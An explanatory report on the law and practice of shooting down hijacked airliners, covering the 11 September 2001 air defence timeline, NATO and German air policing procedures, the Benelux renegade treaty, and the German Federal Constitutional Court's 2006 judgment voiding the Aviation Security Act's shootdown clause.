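# Shooting Down Hijacked Airliners: What the Law Permits and Whether a Machine May Decide

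## What is a renegade aircraft, and why did states write rules for it?

A renegade aircraft is a civil aircraft under the control of people who mean to use it as a weapon, usually by crashing it into a target. The best-known cases occurred on 11 September 2001, when hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, and a fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. A state that detects such an aircraft in time can try to shoot it down, but if it is an airliner, this also kills the passengers and crew who have no part in the attack. Governments and courts have disagreed since 2001 over who may order that and whether a statute can make it lawful. Automated air defences raise the further question of whether a machine could ever make the decision. Much of the argument concerns Germany, where parliament passed a statute allowing such a shot in 2005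 and the constitutional court struck the clause down a year later.

The definition above follows the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The German armed forces (Bundeswehr) use the word more loosely. *Airspace Security*, their undated account of how the air force guards German airspace, applies "renegade" to any case in which someone suspects that a civil aircraft may be used in an attack. The Court's definition depends on what the people at the controls intend, which nobody on the ground or in a fighter alongside can see. Air defenders therefore act on suspicion, and three quite different situations can look much the same to them at first.

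In the older, ordinary kind of hijacking, the hijackers wanted money, a prisoner's release or passage to another country, and they needed the aircraft and hostages intact to bargain with. US procedures before 2001 reflected this. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks, controllers expected the pilot to report the hijacking by radio or a special transponder code, and any fighter escort was to watch discreetly from five miles behind.

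The law treats a military intruder differently. The 1944 *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, usually called the Chicago Convention, classes military aircraft as state aircraft and bars them from flying over another country without its authorisation. A military aircraft's crew answer to a foreign government, and the main danger in firing on it is a clash between states. After three Russian MiGs spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace in September 2025, two NATO officials told RFE/RL (2025) that the aircraft had posed no direct threat and that the alliance's fighters had been right to escort them away.

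Far more often, an airliner has stopped answering the radio. Responding to these loss-of-contact alerts is a routine part of air policing, the peacetime watch that a state keeps over its airspace with radar and armed fighters on standby. The Bundeswehr says German fighters take off for this reason once or twice a month, and gives the example of a crew who had swapped two digits of a radio frequency. The fighter pilots flew alongside and used visual signals, and the airliner's pilot noticed his mistake.

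An aircraft that triggers such an alert can become a suspected renegade even if nothing sinister is happening on board. The Bundeswehr describes an Air India flight to London that lost radio contact over Romania. Hungarian fighter pilots reported that contact had resumed but that they could not see into the cockpit. Because of this and the long silence, NATO's air operations centre classed the flight as a suspected renegade. German authorities alerted nuclear power plants, which took precautions such as partial evacuation. The aircraft kept to its planned course throughout and landed at Heathrow on schedule.

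### 11 September 2001 as the air defenders saw it

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that guards the continent's airspace, had prepared mainly for attack from outside. Its planners ran exercises in which terrorists used aircraft as weapons, but they assumed the aircraft would come from abroad, leaving time to identify them and send up interceptors. By 2001 NORAD had seven alert sites left in the United States, each with two fighters. Two of them, Otis in Massachusetts and Langley in Virginia, served the north-eastern sector, where all four hijackings took place. An order to shoot down a commercial aircraft had to come from the president and the secretary of defence.

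The 9/11 Commission found the existing protocol "unsuited in every respect" to the events of that morning. It was based on the assumptions that a hijacked aircraft would not try to disappear, that there would be time to pass requests up through both the civil aviation authority (the FAA) and the military, and that the hijackers would not be on a suicide mission. On three of the four flights, the hijackers switched off the transponder, which transmits an aircraft's identity and altitude. Controllers then had to look for a bare radar echo, which their screens did not normally display.

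The Commission reconstructed the following times from tapes, radar data and logs. All are in the morning, local time. The second column shows when the north-eastern sector's headquarters first heard of each flight.

| Flight | Air defenders first hear of it | Crash | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:37:52 | 8:46:40 | About nine minutes |
| United 175 | 9:03 | 9:03:11 | None |
| American 77 | 9:34, as missing | 9:37:46 | None of a hijacking; a minute or two of an unidentified aircraft near the White House |
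| United 93 | 10:07 | 10:03:11 | None; the call came four minutes after the crash |

Nine minutes was not enough even for the first flight. The order to scramble the Otis fighters went out at 8:46, the minute in which American 11 struck the North Tower, and the officer directing them still did not know where to send them. At 9:21, more than half an hour after the crash, the FAA told the sector that American 11 was still airborne and heading for Washington. The Langley fighters took off in response to this false report. The sector learned that American 77 was missing only by chance, while its staff were on the telephone asking about American 11. The Langley fighters had flown east over the ocean because of a misunderstanding over their flight plan, and they were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. Nobody had told their lead pilot about hijacked airliners, and when he saw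 the smoke he thought of a Russian cruise missile.

Vice President Dick Cheney gave the authority to shoot even later, at some time between 10:10 and 10:15, from the shelter under the White House, after a military aide reported an aircraft 80 miles out. The aircraft was United 93, which had crashed roughly seven to twelve minutes earlier, when the hijackers flew it into the ground as passengers fought their way towards the cockpit. The Secret Service had been passing reports to the shelter based on a projection of the flight's path. Cheney told the Commission that he was acting on an earlier conversation with President George W. Bush, and Bush also remembered such a conversation. The Commission found no documentary evidence of that call, though it warned that the records were incomplete. Bush confirmed the authority to shoot in a call logged at 10:18.

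The order did not reach the pilots Cheney meant it for. It arrived at the sector's headquarters at 10:31 over NORAD's internal chat system. The sector's commander did not pass it on because he was unaware of its ramifications, and two of his senior officers held it back because they were unsure what the pilots would or should do with it. The pilots over Washington and New York had been told only to identify an aircraft's type and tail number, and they had not shot down any aircraft. At 10:39 Cheney nevertheless told the secretary of defence, Donald Rumsfeld, that the pilots had the order and that he understood they had already shot down a couple of aircraft.

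Meanwhile, a second group of fighters was flying over the same city under the opposite instructions. The Secret Service had asked an Air National Guard general at Andrews, a base outside Washington, to send up aircraft. He told the pilots who took off from 10:42 to fly "weapons free", which meant the lead pilot could decide whether to shoot. Bush and Cheney told the Commission they had not known about these flights.

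Müller writes in *Identifying German Legal Approaches to Terror* (2018) that nobody carried out the shootdown order because the last hijacked aircraft, United 93, had already crashed. That is correct, but the military might not have shot it down even if it had kept flying. The 9/11 Commission estimates that it would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, when the only fighters there had no permission to fire. NORAD officials maintained that they would have stopped it, but the commissioners doubted this.

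The fighters also risked hitting the wrong aircraft. At about 10:30 the shelter received word of another hijacked plane, five to ten miles out. Cheney thought he had a minute or two, and again authorised the fighters to engage what turned out to be a medical helicopter.

### Frankfurt, 5 January 2003

Sixteen months later, in Germany, a 31-year-old student threatened a pilot with a gun at Babenhausen, an airfield south-east of Frankfurt, and took off in a stolen two-seat motor glider. He circled over Frankfurt's banking district and told air traffic controllers that he would crash into the headquarters of the European Central Bank unless he could speak on television and call someone in Baltimore. CBS News' *German Hijacking Scare* reported that he wanted to draw attention to Judith Resnik, an astronaut who died in the Challenger space shuttle in 1986. The authorities evacuated thousands of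 people from the main railway station, two opera houses and several skyscrapers. A police helicopter and two air force Phantom fighters followed him.

According to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary, it became clear after about half an hour that he was confused and acting alone. He flew for about two hours in total, landed at Frankfurt's international airport at 5:11 p.m. and let the police arrest him. Officials said the gun was an imitation, DW's *German Air Security Debate Remains Grounded* (2003) reported. The Irish Times' *Frankfurt in grip of terror amid plane crash threat* reported that police thought the glider too small to do much damage to a building's façade.

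It was much less clear whether the air force could lawfully have fired. Officials first said that if the threat had been larger, the chancellor would have made the decision with the defence minister and a senior regional politician. But five days after that report, DW's *Germany Debates Army's Role After Terror Scare* (2003) reported that two military marksmen had been ready to shoot and that the defence minister, Peter Struck, had no power to let them, because the constitution limited the armed forces' role at home to a threatened invasion, natural catastrophes and large accidents. Struck concluded that the constitution needed amending. The domestic policy spokesman of his own party's parliamentary group replied that the constitution's existing clause on disaster relief was enough, and the head of the police union also saw a legal basis for acting. A specialist panel that had been studying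 the problem since the American attacks had not reached a conclusion.

The two events together led to the German rules. A National Air Security Centre, which brings the air force, the police and air traffic control into one room, began work in 2003 (in July according to the Bundeswehr, on 1 October according to the Court), and the Aviation Security Act followed in January 2005. All four American airliners had carried passengers and crew, whereas the glider carried only the man making the threat, a difference that later proved decisive. When journalists asked a defence ministry spokesman about shooting the glider down, he was worried about the built-up area underneath.

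### The legal ideas behind the dispute

German law on the subject starts from two guarantees in the Basic Law, the constitution of 1949. Article 2(2) protects the right to life but lets the state interfere with it under a statute, which is how a police marksman can lawfully kill a hostage-taker. Article 1(1) declares human dignity inviolable, and no statute may limit it. According to Müller, German law therefore excludes any balancing once a measure violates dignity, however many lives the measure might save. The first question about any killing by the state is whether it violates dignity, because parliament may permit it, under conditions, only if it does not.

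Article 1(1) also obliges the state both to respect dignity and to protect it, and the Court derives from this a duty to protect life. The duty to respect forbids officials to kill, while the duty to protect requires them to shield people from being killed by others. These duties conflict when a renegade airliner threatens people on the ground, because shooting it down to protect them would kill the passengers.

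Where the constitution does allow a right to be limited, the limit must be proportionate. German courts test this in steps. The measure must first serve a legitimate aim. It must also be suitable, which means only that it could further that aim, and necessary, which means that no milder measure would be equally effective. Finally, the harm it does must be reasonable in relation to the good. In the case of the Frankfurt glider, saving the people in the bank's tower is an important enough aim, and cannon fire might have served it. But firing is unnecessary as long as talking the pilot down promises to work equally well, and at the last step officials would have to weigh the harm to people in the streets where the wreckage would fall.

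These rules belong to policing in peacetime. In an armed conflict, forces may attack enemy fighters and military objectives even if civilians die, provided those deaths are incidental to the attack and not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Police may kill only to avert a particular danger that they cannot avert otherwise, and bystanders remain fully protected. Whether a suicide hijacking is a matter of war or of policing is open to argument. "We're at war," Bush told Cheney at about 9:45 on 11 September. The German court held that the shootdowns parliament had authorised would take place "outside of a state of war", and observed that the person at the controls might be a terrorist, an ordinary criminal or someone mentally unstable.

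In international law, Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention requires every state to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, adopted the article in its *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984) after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner. The article has been in force since 1 October 1998, and ICAO lists 164 parties to it. It does not change states' rights and obligations under the United Nations Charter, which include the right of self-defence against an armed attack.

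## Who gives the order, and how does an alert run?

In NATO's European airspace, an alliance headquarters sends up fighters in response to a suspicious aircraft. If the aircraft is suspected of being a renegade, the state whose airspace it is in takes over and decides what the fighters may do. Germany's 2005 statute gave the minister of defence the final decision on whether to shoot. By the time a case reached the minister, controllers, radar crews and fighter pilots would have used much of the available time, mostly to find out whether anything was wrong.

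### From a silent radio to a warning shot

A typical loss-of-contact alert begins when an airliner passes from one air traffic control sector to the next. German airspace has more than 80 sectors. At each boundary the controller gives the pilot a new radio frequency, which the pilot uses to report to the next controller. If the pilot doesn't call, that controller tries to contact the aircraft. The Bundeswehr sets a limit of five minutes, after which the supervisor passes the case to the National Air Security Centre. An alert can also start when a pilot sets the transponder to 7500, the code for a hijacking. Kommando Luftwaffe's *Antrag nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), the German air force command's reply to a freedom of information request, also lists false transponder signals and crews' requests for help among the causes of launches.

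Meanwhile, military radar crews are following the same aircraft. Staff at Germany's two control and reporting centres use 18 military and more than 50 civil radars, and must identify every aircraft over the country within two minutes of detecting it.

NATO's Combined Air Operations Centre at Uedem, near the Dutch border, normally decides whether to launch fighters. It is one of three such centres, along with Torrejón in Spain and Bodø in Norway, which together monitor up to 30,000 air movements a day, according to NATO. The officers at Uedem can launch the Quick Reaction Alert fighters, which stand armed and ready around the clock, or raise their readiness and wait. In 2018 the German fighters flew more than 20 alert missions, and in over 60 other cases their readiness was raised but they stayed on the ground. Kommando Luftwaffe says the National Air Security Centre assesses each case individually,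 partly to avoid sending fighters close to civil aircraft unnecessarily.

If the fighters launch, two Eurofighters fly out together. A controller on the ground guides them to the aircraft, passes on their reports and relays orders to them. The fighter pilots identify the aircraft by eye and contact its crew with internationally agreed visual signals. In Austria, most alert launches follow lost radio contact, and the fighters' presence alone usually gets the crew talking again, as Kleine Zeitung's *Warum Österreichs Eurofighter im Jänner eine Wettererscheinung jagten* (2026) reports.

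If the crew still do not respond, the fighter pilots may not be able to tell why. The German pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit told the Federal Constitutional Court that interceptors can approach a suspicious aircraft only so far, and that what they learn is vague at best, even in ideal weather. It said any judgment about the hijackers' aims would generally remain speculation until the end. The cabin crew union UFO said that news from the cabin has to reach the cockpit and then the ground over channels that fail easily, and that the situation can change within seconds. The Court found no sign that the pilots' assessment was unrealistic and called the union's account plausible.

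The Aviation Security Act of 2005 set out what the armed forces could do next. They first had to monitor the aircraft, warn it and try to redirect it. If that failed, they could force it off course, force it to land, threaten to use force or fire warning shots, whichever was proportionate to the danger. Section 14(3), which the Court struck down in 2006, allowed them to shoot at the aircraft as a last step, but only if the circumstances indicated that someone meant to use it to kill people, and if nothing else could avert the danger. Only the minister of defence, or the member of the government deputising for the minister, could give the order to shoot.

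### Why command changes hands

*NATO Integrated Air Defence System (NATINADS)* (2014), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), traces NATO's peacetime command over fighters to the new Soviet long-range bombers of the mid-1950s. The bombers left much less time for warning and interception, and the allies concluded that they needed to direct their air defences centrally. In December 1955 they made NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) responsible for their common air defence. A 1960 directive placed parts of the national air defences under his operational command even in peacetime. France had reservations and kept most of its home air defence under national command.

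This arrangement was designed for military intruders. Once hostile intent or a hostile act is beyond doubt, SACEUR can declare an aircraft hostile, and the allies may engage it in collective self-defence under the UN Charter. NATO's concept leaves a renegade to the state concerned, which fits the treatment of a peacetime hijacking as a police matter. National laws differ on whether anyone may order an airliner shot down, so an alliance-wide order would be lawful in some members' airspace and unlawful in others'.

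A renegade can at first look like a military intruder or an airliner that has lost radio contact, so NATO can launch the fighters before anyone knows which it is. A government can also launch them if its own information points to a renegade. NATO's command ends, at the latest, when its operations centre classes the aircraft as a renegade. Germany then takes back authority over the fighters, a step the Bundeswehr calls "Revoke Transfer of Authority". If the fighters are already in the air, the same pilots and controller continue the interception, but the pilots' orders now come from the National Air Security Centre.

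This makes the classification important, even though either NATO or the German centre can make it on suspicion, without establishing that an attack is under way. The classification determines who is in command and which precautions begin on the ground. The national authorities must still determine whether the aircraft really is a weapon, using much the same information that NATO had a minute earlier.

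In Germany, the handover takes place within one building at Uedem, which houses both the National Air Security Centre and NATO's operations centre, according to Frequentis' *National Air Policing Center* (2019), a case study by the company that supplied the national centre's communications. The national centre's joint staff keep the ministries informed. This arrangement avoids the separate civil and military reporting chains of 11 September 2001, but someone still has to find and brief the minister.

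### When the fighters belong to another country

In Germany, the fighters and the airspace usually belong to the same state, but elsewhere they often belong to different ones. The Baltic states have no fighters capable of interception, so other allies have sent theirs since March 2004, rotating every four months. The aircraft fly from Šiauliai in Lithuania and, since 2014, also from Ämari in Estonia. Hartl (2026) reports in *Mission in Ämari* that German Eurofighters took over the alert at Ämari in December 2026.

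If an airliner over Estonia became a suspected renegade during that German tour, NATO would give up command. It is less clear whether command would pass to Estonia, which is responsible for the airspace, or to Germany, which is responsible for the pilots. If the Estonian government wanted the airliner shot down, it would be asking German pilots to do something that no German minister could lawfully order at home.

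Allies protect themselves against such situations with caveats, which are national restrictions on what their forces may do under NATO command. JAPCC, a military research centre that works for NATO, notes that a state can invoke its caveats and take back control of aircraft it has assigned to air policing. This lets the sending state avoid an order it considers unlawful, but it could leave the host country without usable fighters when it wants them. In 2014 the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages concluded that German air policing over the Baltic needed no vote in parliament, because nobody expected the pilots to use their weapons.

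Several other countries, like the Baltic states, rely on allies for fighter cover. Hungary and Italy cover Slovenia, while Greece and Italy cover Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Iceland has no permanent cover, but typically receives a detachment of allied fighters three times a year, for three to four weeks each time.

Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg have settled the question of command in a treaty on renegade aircraft, signed in March 2015 and in force since 1 January 2017. Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's online collection of laws, publishes the full text as *Verdrag tussen het Koninkrijk België, het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en het Groothertogdom* (2015). Belgium and the Netherlands take turns providing the fighters for all three countries. When a civil aircraft causes an incident in or near one country's airspace, the country that sent the fighters must transfer tactical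 control of them to the affected country. The fighters may use force only after that transfer, and only if the affected country's responsible minister has authorised it. This is the minister of defence in Belgium and Luxembourg, and the minister of security and justice in the Netherlands. The affected country's law also governs the use of weapons.

The agreement rules out lethal force over Luxembourg, both in its definition of the permitted measures and in its article on operations. Belgian or Dutch fighters may identify an aircraft there, shadow it, order it to land and release warning flares. Warning bursts from their guns also remain possible, since the treaty lists these separately from lethal force. A Belgian pilot who had permission to shoot would lose it on crossing into Luxembourg. An airliner at 800 km/h would cover the country's length of about 80 km from north to south in six minutes,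 so the rule could determine the outcome even though it would apply only briefly.

The three close neighbours that share an alert force under the treaty did not adopt a single position on whether they would be fighting an attacker or stopping a criminal. The treaty's preamble refers to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which concerns armed attack. But the Netherlands added a clause placing any action in its own airspace under the rules for military help to the police in enforcing criminal law.

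States without such an arrangement pass an aircraft from one pair of fighters to the next. When the Air India flight described earlier crossed central Europe, Czech fighters escorted it to the German border, German fighters escorted it across Germany, and a Belgian pair took over at the next border. After each handover, the new crew has a few moments to form its own impression of an aircraft that others have already been watching.

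### The minutes that remain

After an alarm, two armed German Eurofighters must be in the air within 15 minutes, according to SAT.1 Regional's *Zahl der Starts der Luftwaffen-Alarmrotte ist gestiegen*, a news agency report from an air force media day in March 2026. An airliner flying at 800 km/h covers 200 km in that time, so if it is that far from its target when the alarm sounds, it can arrive just as the fighters take off. The crews beat the limit when they can. At the media day they were airborne in 9 minutes and 45 seconds, although a launch in front of invited journalists is a favourable test.

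The table below covers four distances. It assumes that the controllers use their full five minutes before handing the case on, that the launch order follows immediately, and that the fighters then take five minutes to reach the aircraft. At 1,500 km/h they would fly 125 km in that time. The last two columns show what is left once the fighters are alongside.

| Distance from target when the aircraft falls silent | Flying time to target | Time left, launch in 15 min | Time left, launch in 9 min 45 s |
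|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 15 min | None | None |
| 300 km | 22 min 30 s | None | 2 min 45 s |
| 400 km | 30 min | 5 min | 10 min 15 s |
| 600 km | 45 min | 20 min | 25 min 15 s |

On these assumptions, an aircraft less than about 330 km from its target reaches it before fighters that launch at the official limit can intercept the aircraft. That is slightly more than the distance from Munich to Frankfurt. Hijackers who turned an airliner off course during a normal approach to a large airport would leave less time than in any case in the table.

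Only some of the remaining minutes are available for the decision. The fighter pilots first have to look at the aircraft, signal, wait for an answer, warn, and perhaps fire a warning shot. Their report has to reach the minister, and the minister's answer has to come back. The Federal Constitutional Court also heard that nobody should fire when debris is certain to injure or kill people in a densely populated area, so a shot would have to come before the aircraft reached the city. Every 13 km of built-up land on the approach takes away another minute. In the 400 km row, five minutes could easily shrink to two or three.

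Even a harmless case can take longer than this to clear up. The Ukrainian news agency УНІАН's report *Німецькі винищувачі перехопили пасажирський літак* describes a British Airways flight from Cyprus to London that lost radio contact as it approached Germany. Two Eurofighters escorted it for about 15 minutes before its pilots restored contact. The cause of the radio silence was unclear.

German constitutional law made the timetable harder to meet. When the danger extended beyond one federal state, the Act of 2005 required the federal government to decide to deploy the armed forces before they could act. If the government could not decide in time, the minister of defence could do so in consultation with the minister of the interior. The Court objected in 2006 that the constitution requires a decision by the whole cabinet. It recognised that a cabinet could not generally decide fast enough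 in such a case, but held that urgency did not justify leaving the decision to one minister.

More warning is possible. The Air India flight lost contact over Romania, long before it reached Germany, and an attacker who sends the hijack code or makes demands reveals his intentions early. The attackers of September 2001 tried to give no warning, and the table describes an attack closer to theirs.

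### The record of alerts

Published figures show regular alert launches, with no confirmed renegade in the categories they report. *Stenografischer Bericht* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2010), the official record of a parliamentary sitting, includes the government's statement that NATO's centre at Uedem ordered 187 German alert launches between October 2003 and 19 February 2010, or about 30 a year. There were more than 20 in 2018. For 2025, the air force reported about 20 launches by the northern pair of fighters alone, and said the number had risen because of Russia's war against Ukraine.

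The Bundeswehr's undated estimate for loss-of-contact launches works out at 12 to 24 a year. The number of alerts that went beyond that stage is secret. When a member of the public asked how the 2018 cases were distributed across the escalation levels, the air force refused to say because it had classified the details. So nobody can work out from public figures how often a suspected renegade turns out to be a real one.

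Neighbouring countries report similar numbers. Austria's forces dealt with 55 incidents in 2025 and launched fighters 19 times, according to the Bundesministerium für Landesverteidigung's *Bundesheer schützt den österreichischen Luftraum* (2026). In January 2026 Austrian Eurofighters took off in response to a radar target that proved to be an atmospheric reflection, though an army spokesman told Kleine Zeitung that this happens very rarely. Belgian Defence counts about twenty incidents a year on average in Benelux airspace, leading to a dozen launches and around four interceptions.

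The number of fighter launches has become a poor guide to the danger from civil aircraft, because Russian military flights cause so many of them. Kyiv Independent's *NATO fighter jet scrambles increase 250% as Russia tests border* (2026) cites a report by NATO's command for eastern and central Europe that launches along the eastern flank were more than 250 per cent higher in July 2026 than in July 2025. The command attributed the rise to Russian military aircraft flying without a flight plan or transponder signal. TVN24's *Znaczny wzrost liczby przechwyceń rosyjskich samolotów nad wschodnią flanką NATO* (2026) notes that NATO gave no absolute numbers.

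### What the fighter pilots could see

The Air India alert shows that a long silence and an unseen cockpit are enough to make an aircraft a suspected renegade, though neither is evidence of an attack. The nuclear plants then followed a plan that the interior and environment ministries had agreed in advance. Weak evidence is enough to justify partly evacuating a power plant, because a false alarm does tolerable harm, but a decision to shoot would have had to rest on the same evidence.

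On 13 October 2026 the warning was much more specific, and apparently still wrong. A Corendon Boeing 737 flying from Corfu to Nuremberg transmitted the hijack code shortly after 11 a.m., and controllers could no longer reach the cockpit. A Croatian fighter escorted it to the Slovenian border, and German Eurofighters joined it over Germany. According to finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP 4* (2026), a news agency report, the police said they had to assume the worst. The flight was otherwise unremarkable, and the aircraft landed on time at about 12:10. The escort and normal landing were not enough to show that the pilots were still in control, so the Eurofighters stayed overhead until the authorities could rule out another take-off, and the police took almost an hour to give the all-clear. Investigators suspected a faulty radio but had not finished their work.

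The pilots of the two Greek F-16s that intercepted Helios Airways flight 522 could see into its cockpit. On 14 August 2005 the Boeing 737, flying from Larnaca in Cyprus to Athens with 121 people on board, stopped answering the radio and went into a holding pattern near Athens. The fighter pilots saw that the captain's seat was empty, someone was slumped in the first officer's seat, and oxygen masks were hanging in the cabin. Later a man entered the cockpit and sat in the captain's seat, but he did not respond when one of the fighter pilots tried to get his attention.

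The man who took the controls was a flight attendant trying to save the aircraft, but a silent airliner near a capital with an unknown man at the controls closely fits the pattern of a renegade. Greek investigators found that the cabin had failed to pressurise after take-off and that lack of oxygen had disabled the pilots. The hanging masks pointed to this explanation, but the fighter pilots could not tell from them who the man was or what he intended. He had only minutes before the engines began to fail for lack of fuel. The aircraft crashed into hills north-east of Athens, and everyone on board died.

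## What did the German Constitutional Court decide in 2006?

On 15 February 2006 the First Senate of the Federal Constitutional Court declared Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act void for two reasons, thirteen months after it had come into force. The first reason applied to every use of the clause. The federal parliament had no power to pass it, because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief. The second applied only to aircraft with uninvolved people on board, because shooting one down would violate those people's right to life and their dignity.

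### The steps before a shot

In Germany, the federal states, or Länder, are mainly responsible for policing, and the Act treated the air force as assisting their police. Section 13 let the armed forces act when a serious incident in the air gave grounds to expect an "especially grave accident", a phrase taken from the constitution's rules on disaster relief. If the accident threatened a single Land, that Land had to ask for help, and the defence minister decided in consultation with the interior minister. If it threatened several, the cabinet procedure described earlier applied. Parliament expected that the threat would usually involve several Länder. The Bundestag, its lower house, told the Court that an airliner at cruising speed would inevitably cross more than one.

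A decision to deploy the armed forces did not by itself allow them to use force. Sections 14 and 15 set a condition for each of the steps outlined earlier.

| Provision | What the armed forces could do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Section 15(1) | Check the aircraft, warn it, divert it | A request from air traffic control |
| Section 14(1) | Force it off course or force it to land | Warning and diverting had failed |
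| Section 14(1) | Threaten force or fire warning shots | Warning and diverting had failed |
| Section 14(3) | Shoot at the aircraft | Someone evidently meant to use it to kill people, nothing else could avert the present danger, and the defence minister or the minister's cabinet deputy gave the order |

The Act did not rank the measures in Section 14(1). Under Section 14(2), commanders had to choose whichever was likely to do the least harm to individuals and the public, and to end it once it had served its purpose. The air force's chief of staff had to tell the defence minister without delay about any situation that might lead to such measures.

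Section 14(3) contained no condition about who was on board, and the parties that had passed it disagreed about whether it allowed killing uninvolved people. The Greens, then part of the governing coalition, told the Federal Constitutional Court they had voted for the clause on the understanding that it did not. The Court rejected this reading because the wording contained no such limit and the government's explanatory memorandum had mentioned the danger to people on board without distinguishing attackers from victims. At the hearing in November 2005, most of the Bundestag's representatives also confirmed that the clause covered aircraft with innocent people on board, at least in theory.

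### Who complained, and who defended the clause

The dispute began before the Act became law, and in parliament it was mainly about whether the constitution allowed the armed forces to do this job at all. The Christian Democratic opposition and the Länder proposed bills to amend the constitution, but none passed. Lepsius reports in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, a commentary on the judgment, that the federal president, Horst Köhler, put aside his constitutional concerns when he signed the Act.

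Burkhard Hirsch, a lawyer and former vice-president of the Bundestag, brought the case with five others. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), lists the six as four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain.

None of the six complainants had been on a hijacked aircraft. A person who challenges a German statute must normally show that it presently and directly affects their own fundamental rights. The six said that they flew often, for work and privately, and the judges accepted that the clause was sufficiently likely to affect them. This was generous, since the chance that any one passenger would be shot down was minute, but a stricter approach would have made the clause almost impossible to challenge in advance. Directness was harder to show, because the clause would harm nobody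 until a minister gave an order. The Court makes an exception when a person cannot reasonably be expected to challenge the later act, and it held that nobody had to wait until they were the victim of a shootdown.

The complainants argued that the Act let the minister decide the value of their lives based on how many people were on board and how long they probably had left to live. They said the state may not kill some people to try to save a larger number. They also pointed out that the police laws of all the Länder ruled out the deliberate killing of bystanders. In their view, parliament had evaded this rule by describing the operation as assistance to the police and then replacing the police laws with its own Act.

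The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the judgment of the First Senate of 15 February 2006* (2006), an older English translation, includes the replies. The Bundestag argued that the hijacker turns the passengers into objects, while the state only reacts. It said parliament could either do nothing or pass a rule at the edge of what law can regulate, and that the clause gave the minister and the soldiers a legal justification. The federal government argued that the state also had to protect the people on the ground, and that its duty not to kill did not automatically come first.

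The Bundestag and the government also maintained that the clause would hardly ever lead to the shooting down of an airliner with passengers. The Bundestag called the situation almost inconceivable in a small, densely populated country. The government claimed that the strict conditions ruled out shooting at an aircraft with uninvolved people on board. It still argued that killing those people would be lawful, and the Court had to judge the clause as permitting it.

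The states of Bavaria and Hesse agreed with the complainants that the clause was unconstitutional, but only because of the limits on using the armed forces. They did not think that human dignity always ruled out shooting down a hijacked airliner. The soldiers' association objected that the clause gave no criteria for weighing lives against lives and left pilots torn between the duty to obey and their own conscience. It also argued that the clause did not reliably protect soldiers from prosecution or claims for damages, including in foreign courts.

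### Why parliament lacked the power

Article 87a(2) of the Basic Law allows the armed forces to operate for purposes other than defence only where the constitution expressly permits it. Parliament added this rule in 1968, and the Court interprets the permissions strictly according to their wording. The relevant permission is in Article 35, which allows a Land (federal state) to request the armed forces' help in a disaster or an especially grave accident, and allows the federal government to send them itself when the danger extends beyond one Land.

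Some supporters of the clause had hoped to avoid Article 35 by treating a terrorist attack as a matter of defence. According to Lepsius, the judges refused because they held to a traditional idea of war as an attack by armed forces. Their stated reason, in the full German text published as HRRS's *BVerfG 1 BvR 357/05 (Erster Senat)* (2006), was narrower. They said parliament had designed Sections 13 to 15 of the Act as rules for helping the police under Article 35, so those sections were not about defence.

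The government won two preliminary points on Article 35. The Court accepted that a crash can be an "accident" even if someone causes it on purpose. It also rejected Bavaria and Hesse's argument that the accident must already have happened, holding that it was enough for a disaster to be almost certain.

The clause failed because of the weapons it involved. Article 35 lets the armed forces help with a police task, so the judges concluded that they may use only the kinds of weapons that the police have, which do not include a fighter's on-board weapons. The judges found support in the article's history. The government's original draft had made soldiers available "as police forces", and although parliament later dropped the phrase, the Court saw no sign that parliament had wanted to allow heavier weapons. The parliamentary committee's examples of tasks for soldiers were sealing off endangered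 land and directing traffic. The background to the article was the Hamburg flood of 1962, when soldiers had helped the city's police.

Under this reading, the air force could help prevent a crash, but not with the weapons it would need to stop an airliner. It could not fire even on an empty aircraft, because the objection did not depend on who was on board. The full Court partly abandoned this reading in 2012.

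The judges also objected that Section 13 let the defence minister act in place of the cabinet. Parliament could not easily have fixed this by redrafting the section, because the full cabinet would generally have been too slow to act.

Lepsius notes that the judges could have stopped there, because the lack of power was enough to make the whole clause void. He thinks they "bowed to public expectations" by going further. But if they had ruled only on the question of power, a new majority could have amended the constitution to give the armed forces new powers and passed the same clause again. The further ruling prevented this because it rested on human dignity, and Article 79(3) forbids amendments that touch human dignity.

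### Why the shot violates dignity

The Court tested the clause against the guarantee of dignity by applying the object formula, under which the state must not make a person a mere object. Taken literally, this would be far too broad, because a state also makes use of people when it summons witnesses or calls up soldiers. Under the Court's narrower reading, public authority violates dignity when it treats people in a way that fundamentally calls into question their status as subjects with rights of their own, and so fails to respect the value that every human being has. Whether it has done so depends on the situation.

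The judges therefore looked at the moment when the minister would give the order. By then, the hijackers have turned the aircraft into a weapon, and the passengers and crew are trapped on board and can no longer influence what happens to them. The judges agreed with the Bundestag that the hijackers treat these people as objects, but held that the state does the same if it fires. The passengers cannot escape the fighter jets any more than they can escape the hijackers, and the state deliberately shoots them down along with the aircraft. It uses their deaths as a means of saving others, though some scholars dispute that description. In the Court's view, this takes away the rights of people who themselves need protection.

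The Court's reasoning did not depend on how many people might be aboard the aircraft or at the target, and the Court set no number above which shooting the aircraft down would become lawful.

### What the pilots and cabin crews told the Court

The judges then considered how much the minister would know. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit and the cabin crew union UFO had told them how difficult it is to see or hear what is happening on board, as described in the previous section. The pilots' association said that if the crew could no longer report a hijacking to the ground, the authorities might misread the situation from the start.

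Vereinigung Cockpit also said that if the minister waited for established facts, the order would probably come too late. To be effective without disproportionately endangering people below, the shot would have to come early, before anyone could be sure it was necessary. The pilots concluded that the Act could work only if the state was often prepared to overreact.

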